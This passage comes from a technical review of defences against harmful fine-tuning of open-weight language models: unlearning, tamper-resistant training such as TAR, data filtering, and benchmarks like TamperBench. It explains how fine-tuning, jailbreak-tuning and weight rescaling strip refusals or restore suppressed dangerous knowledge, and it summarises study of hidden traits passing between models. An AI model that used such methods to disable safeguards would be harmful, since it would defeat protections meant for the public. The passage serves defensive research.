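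They attribute this to too little training. Their budget allowed only 300 million tokens of distillation, 0.015% of the 2 trillion Google had used to train the model. With that budget, α = 0.35 lowered MMLU from 55% to 37%, and α = 0.6 lowered it to 25%, which is no better than guessing. The explanation is plausible, since a large developer could repair much heavier damage, but these experiments don't test it. Without noise, the damage at α = 0.25 only multiplies every weight by 0.75, which anyone could reverse by multiplying by 4/3. The distillation that followed must therefore have removed any knowledge that the weights lost.

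### When outputs carry hidden traits

Distillation into random weights works only if the teacher's outputs don't carry the suppressed knowledge to the student. They might, because the teacher computes its outputs with weights that still store the knowledge. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write number sequences with no apparent connection to that trait. A student fine-tuned on the numbers acquired the trait too. This generally happened only when the teacher and student started from the same base model.

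Cloud and colleagues also prove that a small step of imitation cannot move a student away from a teacher that started from the same weights. The core of the argument is short. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small vector Δ. On any input, their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A gradient step of size η that reduces half the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is

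η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. The input doesn't matter, so imitating the teacher on numbers can also pull the student towards the weights that make the teacher prefer owls. If the student starts from unrelated random weights, Δ is no longer small, and the approximation behind the argument fails.

The two sets of experiments are consistent. Lee and colleagues' randomly initialised student shares no starting point with its teacher, so it copies the teacher's behaviour on the training texts without directly acquiring the knowledge behind it. UNDO's damaged copy is an intermediate case, since it starts from a shrunken version of the teacher's own weights. Imitation might pull it back towards those weights, including the parts that store the suppressed ability. Lee and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would account for their finding that resistance increases with α. It also implies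 that a developer who distils an unlearned model into another copy of the original model shouldn't expect the same protection.

### Which changes to the weights resist relearning

UNDO takes a lot of compute, partly because it damages all the weights. If some simpler property of the weights determined resistance to relearning, a developer could aim for that property directly. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) looked for such a property in small image classifiers, where retraining takes little enough compute to provide an exact baseline.

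Researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and unlearned 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual ones because a model retrained without typical pictures still recognises them, so typical pictures can't show whether a model has forgotten. A model retrained without the 500 pictures recognised a little under half of them, and several unlearned models came close to that. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on only the retain set, which is the rest of the training data. The retrained model's accuracy on the 500 pictures didn't change, but that of some unlearned models rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. The fine-tuning data didn't contain those pictures, so these models must have retained information about them after unlearning.

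Siddiqui and colleagues compared two possible predictors of this recovery, the Euclidean distance between the original and unlearned weights and the linear mode connectivity between the two models. To test connectivity, they mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions and measured the accuracy of each mixture. The models are linearly connected if accuracy stays high across all the mixtures. The methods that failed worst had moved the weights only a short distance and left the models connected. For the retrained model and the more resistant methods, a range of intermediate mixtures had low accuracy.

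How far a method moved the weights predicted resistance to relearning better than whether it created a stretch of low accuracy. A method designed to create such a stretch succeeded, but it moved the weights relatively little and resisted relearning less well than two methods that moved them further. One of those two adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set, and the other rewards distance from the original weights during training. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, but the most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on new images. Rounding the weights, which restores forgotten text in language models, did not restore the forgotten aeroplanes, so resistance to one attack doesn't imply resistance to the other.

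Distance from the original weights cannot be the whole explanation, because reordering an unlearned model's neurons would greatly increase that distance without making relearning any harder. Chen and colleagues similarly object that a random or destructive change to a language model also moves its weights far from the original, and the model then seems to resist relearning because it no longer works. They argue that which weights move matters more than how far they move. In a layer that multiplies inputs by weights, the gradient for each weight is proportional to its input. If an input is zero whenever the model reads harmless text, fine-tuning on harmless text cannot change the weights attached to it. Edits to those weights will therefore survive such fine-tuning, but it may undo edits to weights that harmless text also uses.

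Their score for an unlearned model compares the squared change in each weight with two measures of importance. A weight counts as important for the forget set if it is large and its input is more active on forgotten text than on retained text, and the reverse holds for the retain set. The score is

cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

where D lists the squared changes, F the importance for the forget set and R the importance for the retain set. The cosine measures how well two lists line up, whatever their overall size. A high score means that unlearning changed the weights that matter for the forgotten text and left the others alone.

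Across 30 unlearned Llama models that still worked properly, this score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of forgotten text that came back after fine-tuning on both forgotten and retained data, compared with −0.36 for distance. The score separates methods that change selected weights from those that change nearly all of them a little, but it hardly distinguishes among methods of the second type. The theoretical argument is also weaker when the attacker has some of the forgotten text, because that text activates the inputs that harmless text leaves at zero.

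Chen and colleagues used the same idea to build an unlearning method that sets selected weights to zero. It lowered the Qwen model's cybersecurity score to 42.9%. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the score was 41.7%, whereas the RMU version's score had risen back to 55.2%. But the method also lowered the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, and a cybersecurity score of 43% is still far above chance, so users could still get much of the targeted knowledge by asking for it.

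## Safeguards built to survive fine-tuning

Many developers leave dangerous knowledge in their models and train them to refuse harmful requests instead. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed how easily fine-tuning undoes that training. They studied Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI's customers could fine-tune without seeing its weights. A few training examples written to undo the refusals were enough to compromise them. A customer could also weaken them by accident when fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets.

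Casper and colleagues report that there are now thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A refusal rate measured before release describes only the released weights, and anyone who has those weights can change them. After a few dozen training steps, the same model may refuse almost nothing.

### A claim about every model within reach

To say anything useful about weight holders, a developer has to make a claim about the models that fine-tuning could produce. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model still scores well on safety after a broad range of strong attacks. To make this precise, let F be a family of attacks, such as all fine-tuning runs on certain kinds of data, and let B be a budget, such as 500 updates of the weights. An attack A turns the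 weights θ into new weights A(θ). If S measures how safe a model's outputs are, the safeguard holds at level s when

S(A(θ)) ≥ s for every attack A in F that costs at most B

This is a behaviour-level claim because S depends only on outputs. It covers all the weights that the attacks can reach from θ within the budget. An ordinary refusal rate is the special case in which the budget is zero.

The same claim can be stated in terms of N(θ), the smallest number of updates with which some attack in the family brings the safety score below s. If the budget B is a number of updates, the safeguard holds exactly when N(θ) is greater than B. An attack that succeeds in 50 updates proves that N(θ) is at most 50, which refutes any claim of tamper resistance for a budget of 50 or more. Even a hundred failed attacks can't fully confirm such a claim, because an untried attack in the family might succeed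 within the budget.

Tamirisa and colleagues add two conditions to keep the definition from becoming trivial. The safeguarded model must stay useful, because otherwise overwriting a model with noise would make it perfectly tamper-resistant. They also exclude attackers who can spend a large share of what the original pre-training cost, since they could train their own model without safeguards.

Models with identical outputs can differ in tamper resistance, as the toy model f(x) = abx shows. With the weights (2, 3) or (20, 0.3), it returns 6 on the input 1. Suppose an attacker trains it towards an output of 10 on that input, using half the squared error as the loss, and succeeds once the output is within 1 of the target. With a step size of 0.01, the attack succeeds after 8 updates from (2, 3), but from (20, 0.3) the output overshoots to 22, then −26, then 113. With a step size of 0.001, the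 attack from (20, 0.3) succeeds after 3 updates, so a tester who tried only the larger step size might wrongly think that rescaling the weights had protected the model.

The choice of attack family F matters as much as the budget. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls resistance to harmful fine-tuning an incomplete standard, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity much more easily, without changing any weights. A model could meet the formal definition when F contains only fine-tuning attacks but fail it if F also includes these methods.

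### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a method that simulates attacks during training. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then repeats four steps.

1. An inner loop copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 updates, as an attacker would.
2. The method measures how badly the safeguard has failed in the attacked copy, and computes the gradient that would reduce this failure.
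3. It computes another gradient that keeps the model's performance and internal activity on harmless text close to what they were.
4. An outer loop applies both gradients to the weights from before the attack.

In symbols, the outer loop looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average of L_safe(A(θ)) over the simulated attacks + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

where L_safe is the failure of the safeguard after an attack, L_retain is the damage to harmless abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each counts. An exact gradient of the first term would have to track how a small change in θ alters all 64 updates of the attack. TAR avoids this by treating the shift from θ to A(θ) as fixed, so it can apply the gradient found at the attacked weights directly to θ.

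The choice of L_safe was crucial. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high entropy, which means that the attacked model spreads its probability evenly over possible next tokens. After enough outer steps, this blocked the simulated attacker throughout the attack. They also tried maximizing the attacker's training loss, but that loss exploded during the first few updates and was low again later in the attack.

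They applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 750 outer steps per subject, then attacked it with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, by default for 500 updates each. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP questions for TAR and the unlearning method RMU. Guessing scores 25%, and the scores after attack are averages over all the attacks.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before attack | RMU, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack |
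|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

Fine-tuning restored most of what RMU had suppressed but little of what TAR had suppressed. However, TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which is a large loss for a model intended for practical use.

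An average over attacks is also weaker than the formal claim, which has to hold for every attack. TAR's biology score of 35.2% would result if five of the 26 attacks restored the full 70.5% and the other 21 left the score at about 27%. A real attacker would use one of the five. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR inconsistently resisted parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights, and some step sizes unlike those in the simulated attacks. They expect developers to be able to patch such gaps one at a time, but the patches would not reach copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

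### Changing representations without simulating an attack

Other methods try to make harmful behaviour hard to restore by changing how the model represents harmful requests internally. One of them, Representation Rerouting, trains the model so that its activations on harmful inputs are orthogonal to the original model's activations on the same inputs. Later layers then cannot use these activations as they used the original ones. Unlike TAR's, its training objective does not account for how fine-tuning would change the released weights.

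Tamirisa and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary refusal training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After each of five fine-tuning attacks, they ran a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and counted how often the model gave a harmful answer.

| Safeguard | Conversation score before attack (MT-Bench) | Harmful answers after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 8.1 | 72.5% |
| Representation Rerouting | 8.0 | 84.8% |
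| TAR | 6.3 | 63.9% |

Representation Rerouting resisted jailbreak prompts before the fine-tuning, with almost no loss in conversation quality. After fine-tuning, it did worse than ordinary refusals. TAR did better, but nearly two-thirds of the jailbreaks still worked, so it protects refusals much less well than it protects against questions about dangerous knowledge.

### Small changes to the attack

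These figures apply only to the attacks tested, and similar attacks can give different results. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined several safeguards that were supposed to survive fine-tuning and warned against relying on them in their current state. Casper and colleagues cite the work as evidence that results are sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of a training run such as its step size. A safeguard can look durable in its designers' tests and fail when someone else uses different settings, just as the toy model seemed safe at one step size and failed at another.

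According to Casper and colleagues, designers often report that their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

Even a safeguard that survived thousands of fine-tuning steps might not stop many people. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The number of steps is also only a rough measure of effort, since one step may use eight training examples or eight hundred. Finding suitable data and knowing how to run the training could be larger obstacles than the computation. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that expertise will matter less once attackers have AI models that can do the engineering for them. Tamper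 resistance would then mostly make attacks more expensive.

### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same nine attacks to make results comparable. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR and Representation Rerouting. Six of the attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful data, and two fine-tuned it on harmless data. The ninth altered the model's internal activity while it ran, without changing its weights.

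For each model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. Searching for the worst point within reach comes closer to the formal definition than taking an average does.

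At least one attack raised each of the 21 models' harmfulness scores above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective attack on 14 of the models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training data with a jailbreak prompt. Fine-tuning on harmless data also increased harmfulness, with little loss of ability.

The limit on lost ability makes the scores more meaningful, because a model that complies with every request but has lost most of its ability is less dangerous than its harmfulness score suggests. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning answered 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, down from 59% before the attack.

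TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. CRL, a method that extends Representation Rerouting, kept the full 45%, but its worst harmfulness score was 0.87. CRL did reduce accidental harm, with an average harmfulness of 0.26 after fine-tuning on harmless data, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

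These results don't directly contradict TAR's low WMDP scores after attack, because Hossain and colleagues tested refusals, while Tamirisa and colleagues got their best results on knowledge. Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models. TAR reduced average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to between 7% and 9%, and average harmfulness after attack was still at least 0.70.

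### Customers of fine-tuning services

Some of these defences did much better against a weaker attack, which used at most 64 updates and a dataset with only 2% harmful examples. With settings tuned against that attack, a defence called Booster reduced the post-attack harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. A variant of TAR reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 0.39 to 0.22. Against a full-strength attack, neither defence kept harmfulness below 0.82 on any model.

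The weaker attack is irrelevant to open weights, because anyone who holds the weights can always keep training. It is more relevant to fine-tuning services, where the provider can limit the number of updates, fix the training algorithm and reject data that looks harmful. These controls shrink both the family of attacks and the budget in the formal definition, so a safeguard too weak for an open release might still be adequate for a service.

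Providers also have defences that are unavailable after an open release. They can add safety examples to the customer's data during training, or restore the model's refusals afterwards. They can then measure the model's refusal rate before serving it, and the customer cannot change the model further without going through the provider.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI argued in a policy brief (Stanford HAI, 2024) that these services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. But the provider of a closed model can still withdraw it if it turns out to be harmful, whereas a developer who publishes the weights has to decide beforehand whether the worst version anyone could make is acceptable.

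### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to estimate that worst version before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals and measured what it could do without them (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Like a claim of tamper resistance, their claim covers every model an attacker could produce, but it puts an upper bound on dangerous abilities and doesn't depend on any safeguard surviving.

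The imagined attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools and a near-final version of the model. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to 0% without harming its general abilities. They then trained two versions, neither of which they released, to be as capable as possible, one in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and the other in cybersecurity, using 264 hacking puzzles.

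Fine-tuning greatly raised the model's scores on some biology tests. Human experts score about 20% on a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored higher than the experts. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The study's main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level in its safety rules for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. In outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

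Cybersecurity training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools. Every version scored below o3 on the puzzles. In simulated attacks on a computer network, no model succeeded without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded from these results that the fine-tuned model was probably below the High level, since it was no more capable overall than o3, which was also below it. They also concluded that the release would add little risk, because on most biology tests at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss without a browser. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

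gpt-oss probably adds even less to the risk than it appeared to in the comparison with other open models. Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same training, which would probably have raised their scores.

The conclusion about the High level is less secure because it depends on how hard the testers tried. They used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they acknowledge that further pre-training on the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out might have improved the model more. They tried several other ways to raise its cybersecurity scores, but none added more than four percentage points. However, the weights will remain available, so attackers will be able to use methods invented after August 2025.

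Comparing each release with earlier ones can also miss a gradual increase in risk. If ten developers in turn release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little, although together they may have taken open models past the High level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend considering absolute risk as well. They expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High level, and that safe releases will then need new methods, such as ways to stop people from tuning a model towards certain tasks.

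### What developers report when they release weights

Few developers publish anything comparable. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten language model families released between January and October 2025, choosing the most downloaded from each of ten leading organisations. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss reported tampering tests, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. The documentation for the image and video generators they checked mentioned neither. Developers may run tests without reporting them, but outsiders then have only the refusal rate of the released weights as evidence. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from public disclosures, and added that Meta generally publishes no figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models.

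*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote it for Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. Casper and colleagues' earlier survey of ten model families included Z.AI's GLM-4.5, whose documentation mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard they looked for.

Tse and colleagues want developers to simulate tampering before they release a frontier model, and to give auditors full access to its weights and internal states. Tests of tamper resistance should cover everything someone with the weights could do to the model, including pruning, quantization and merging as well as fine-tuning. Developers should judge a model by the abilities a well-resourced attacker could extract from it, and compare these with what existing tools offer. An open model could therefore count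 as dangerous even if the same measured abilities would be acceptable in a model behind an API.

The results place a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned versions, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the release should be restricted or gradual, for example to approved researchers first. In the red zone, the developer does not release the model until after evaluating it again. Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of the gradual approach. Selected security partners evaluated the model first, other users then got access through an API, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

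This standard requires much more evidence than most developers have published, but it leaves them a lot of discretion. Tse and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds by an overall judgement of the model's abilities, its likely attackers, the conditions of its use and how well society could cope with harm. They accept that developers with different attitudes to risk will reach different conclusions about the same model.

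## Filtering dangerous material out of training data

A developer who has not yet trained a model can leave dangerous texts out of its training data. This produces the retrained model that unlearning methods try to match, so ε and δ are both zero with respect to the removed documents and no further proof is needed. By the post-processing rule, a perfectly certified unlearned model would respond to any attack just as the filtered model does. Tests of filtered models therefore show the most protection that such a certificate could offer.

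### How the filter worked

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and the others on filtered versions. The filter targeted the knowledge covered by the biology questions in WMDP. This knowledge is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons.

The filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from thousands of papers on the subject. It flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms, which came to 8.42% of the main training data, or about 35 million of 410 million documents. A small classifier could then restore the flagged documents it classified as harmless.

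The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the program had flagged. The "weak" filter did the same for the main training data but used the classifier in the last phase of training, where it cut the share of removed documents from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation that training did, even with the classifier running throughout.

In a test that included ordinary web pages, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were irrelevant, so the filter discards a lot of harmless biology. The removed documents had no influence on the weights, but the model may have learned the same facts from a document the filter missed, or be able to infer them from general biology. The parameter-level claim that certain documents had no influence is therefore weaker than a claim that the model lacks knowledge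 of the subject.

### What the filtered models knew

| Model | Dangerous knowledge, multiple choice | Dangerous knowledge, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Random guessing would score about 25% on both tests of dangerous knowledge. The last column shows the average score on four general tests, including MMLU, which filtering changed by less than two points.

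O'Brien and colleagues had to fix the WMDP test first, because a model can score well on it without any knowledge of biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three larger language models scored between 50% and 55% when given the answer options without the question. The researchers dropped the 405 questions that all three answered correctly this way, and the multiple-choice column covers the remaining 868. For the other column, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so it could not compare the options.

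With the answer options hidden, the filtered models scored at about the level of guessing. On multiple choice, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, which could come from leftover knowledge, general biology or further test-taking tricks. Extra training on nearly 99,000 filtered multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered model by about two points each. The gap between them remained, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores.

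### Ten thousand updates of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 updates on 305 million tokens of scientific papers, including papers that the WMDP questions came from. They did the same to unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which uses the same objective as Representation Rerouting. The filtered models resisted this attack best, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards.

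The two approaches differed even more clearly after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly disabled circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous knowledge. Deeb and Roger's unlearned models recovered facts the attacker never supplied, because the facts were still in the weights. A filtered model has few or no such facts to recover, so an attacker has to supply them.

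O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 updates is not very many. According to a longer version of the paper (2025), the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used less than 0.06% as much text as the original training. Anyone able to run a hundred updates could probably run many thousands. Good data may be harder to get, since WMDP's texts and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Data quality also affected the results. The weakly filtered model learned less when fine-tuned on 80,000 of the filtered-out documents than when fine-tuned on the scientific papers.

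O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the filter with false information, but this failed. They had a language model rewrite the papers to include errors, then mixed the results into the last phase of training. Afterwards, the filtered models often scored higher on tests of dangerous knowledge. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models better at guessing the right option.

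### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if somebody puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when given the abstract. A score near chance on a closed-book test is therefore weak evidence of how the same weights will perform in a product that can search the web.

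Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them answer badly even when the question came with an abstract containing the answer. Fine-tuning removed this protection, and no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

In the longer version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right document with a search tool could also read it without the model's help. This limits the damage from looking up facts, though a model might still explain or combine documents that the attacker couldn't understand alone. For a model behind an API, the weakness could be useful, because a provider could keep sensitive biology out of the weights and give vetted researchers access to it through a separate database.

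How well filtering works also seems to depend on the kind of harm. In earlier research, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these studies and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in only a small share of documents, but works less well for tendencies that need no special knowledge, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply.

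### Why identical outputs can hide different learning speeds

The filtered models may learn slowly in fine-tuning because they have no information to build on, but *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that missing information cannot guarantee slow learning. The argument starts from how function-preserving changes affect training.

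The toy model f(x) = abx is enough to derive the effect. Suppose an attacker trains it on the input 1 towards a target y, with half the squared error as the loss. The error is e = ab − y. The gradient for a is e × b and the gradient for b is e × a, so a step of size η gives the new output

(a − ηeb)(b − ηea) = ab − ηe(a² + b²) + η²e²ab

For small steps the last term hardly matters. Each update then shrinks the error by the fraction η(a² + b²), so the speed of learning depends on a² + b², while the output depends only on ab.

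The weights (2, 3) and (20, 0.3) both give 6x, but a² + b² is 13 for the first pair and about 400 for the second. With a target of 10 and a step size of 0.001, one update moves the output from 6 to 6.05 for the first pair and to 7.60 for the second. With a step size of 0.01, one update to (20, 0.3) moves the output about four times as far as needed, so it overshoots the target by about three times the original error. This is why the attack on (20, 0.3) failed at the larger step size and succeeded at the smaller one.

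An attacker could compensate in this toy model by using a step size of 1/(a² + b²), which brings either pair of weights to within 0.6 of the target in one update. This is harder in large networks, because rescaling affects different weights differently. Training from (20, 0.3) changes the outputs exactly as training from (2, 3) would if a had a step size 100 times smaller and b had one 100 times larger, and no single step size for the whole network can reproduce the effect of those two step sizes.

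These formulas hold for plain gradient descent. Rosati and colleagues note that other optimisers need their own analysis, and developers usually fine-tune language models with optimisers that adjust each weight's step size during training.

A developer could also use function-preserving changes defensively. *WARP* (Maheri et al., 2025) applies them before or during unlearning to shrink the gradients on the forget set, which makes it harder for an attacker to work out what the model forgot. However, a simple rescaling is a weak defence against fine-tuning, because anyone with the weights can rescale them again before training.

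### No information, and one update to learn

Rosati and colleagues also give an example in which a model contains no information about a task but learns it in one update. The input x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the right answer is x. The model has one weight, a, and outputs a × x. It starts with a = 0, so it outputs 0 on every input, and neither its outputs nor its weight reveals the right answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², which has a gradient of −1 at a = 0. One gradient step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model then answers every input correctly.

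A version with two weights shows how little the outputs reveal. The toy model abx outputs 0 everywhere with the weights (0, 1) and also with (0, 0). From (0, 1), one step of size 1 leads to (1, 1), which is correct on every input. From (0, 0), both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes anything. One model learns the task immediately and the other never does, although both contain the same information about it, namely none. (A weight holder could get the second model moving by nudging its weights first.)

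The example satisfies Deeb and Roger's definition of complete removal, and filtering could produce it, since a developer who never trains the weight a leaves it at 0. A guarantee based only on how much information a model contains would have to cover this case, so it could never ensure resistance to more than one update. The model learns quickly because its input is already in a form that suits the task. A filtered language model is in a similar position if it has still learned the vocabulary, reasoning and general biology that make papers on viruses easy to follow.

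Rosati and colleagues also show that a model can contain complete information about an example and still relearn it almost no faster than a model that never saw it. Suppose a model outputs a single number that starts at 0, and it trains once on a secret target that is either +1 or −1. With a step size of 0.1, the number becomes 0.1 or −0.1. Twenty further updates towards a harmless target of 0 shrink it to about 0.012 or −0.012. The sign still reveals the secret. But if an attacker then trains the model towards the secret target with the same step size, the model needs 22 updates to get within 0.1 of the target, the same number as a model that never saw the secret.

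### Rescaling the Deep Ignorance models

To see whether this matters in practice, Rosati and colleagues used the unfiltered and strongly filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues had released. As in the toy model, they rescaled pairs of weights that the network multiplies together, which changes the outputs only by rounding error. They then fine-tuned each version on 1,173 WMDP biology questions for 293 updates and tested it on 100 others.

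| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on the 100 other questions | Median updates to reach 60% on the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, rescaling removed the filtered model's disadvantage and made the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude in their introduction that the tamper resistance of the Deep Ignorance models is "simply" an artefact of how the weights represent the function, and that filtering may add little or no resistance.

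The experiment is too small for that conclusion. Each row is an average of three runs that differed only in the order of the questions, and the same model's results typically varied by several points between runs. All runs used plain gradient descent with a single step size and stopped after 293 updates, whereas O'Brien and colleagues continued for 10,000 and trained on papers instead of test questions. There was also little difference in speed to explain. Even without rescaling, the filtered model needed only 25 more updates than the unfiltered one to reach 60% accuracy, and the researchers measured accuracy only every 25 updates.

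The comparison also leaves out the most important case, an unfiltered model rescaled to learn faster. Rosati and colleagues argue, correctly, that a guarantee has to hold for the fastest-learning version an attacker can produce. A fair test of filtering would therefore compare the fastest-learning filtered version with the fastest-learning unfiltered version. If rescaling also speeds up the unfiltered model, the filtered model may still learn more slowly.

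On the 100 questions the models had not trained on, the gap between the unfiltered model and the rescaled filtered one was six points, down from almost 15. With so few questions, a six-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the result doesn't show whether the gap closed.

It is also unclear how much knowledge of biology these scores measure. Rosati and colleagues used the full set of questions, including those that O'Brien and colleagues had dropped because models could answer them from the options alone. The rescaled filtered model scored 54.0%, which is within the range that the three larger models reached without reading the questions. Fine-tuning may have taught it which options tend to be right, and filtering cannot prevent a model from learning that.

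The attack may have damaged the slowed-down unfiltered model as well as teaching it slowly. The model scored 42.7%, well below the 52.8% that O'Brien and colleagues measured for the unfiltered model on the full question set before any fine-tuning. The two groups used different sets of questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

Rosati and colleagues are more careful in their discussion than in their introduction. They limit their finding on the Deep Ignorance models to the runs and budget they tested, and say that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack. Their proofs show, independently of the experiment, that missing information alone cannot guarantee slow learning. O'Brien and colleagues had reported measurements, not a guarantee. Their 10,000-update results still stand, but the challenge is a good reason to repeat them with rescaled weights and several optimisers.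 It doesn't affect the finding that harmless fine-tuning restores none of the filtered knowledge.

### A model that never knew can learn faster

In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues compared unlearning material with never having learned it. They trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles into four subjects. They then "scrubbed" two subjects by pushing the model's internal representations of those articles towards its representations of articles on the other two. Accuracy on the scrubbed subjects fell to 53%, about the level of guessing, while accuracy on the other two rose from 82% to 96%.

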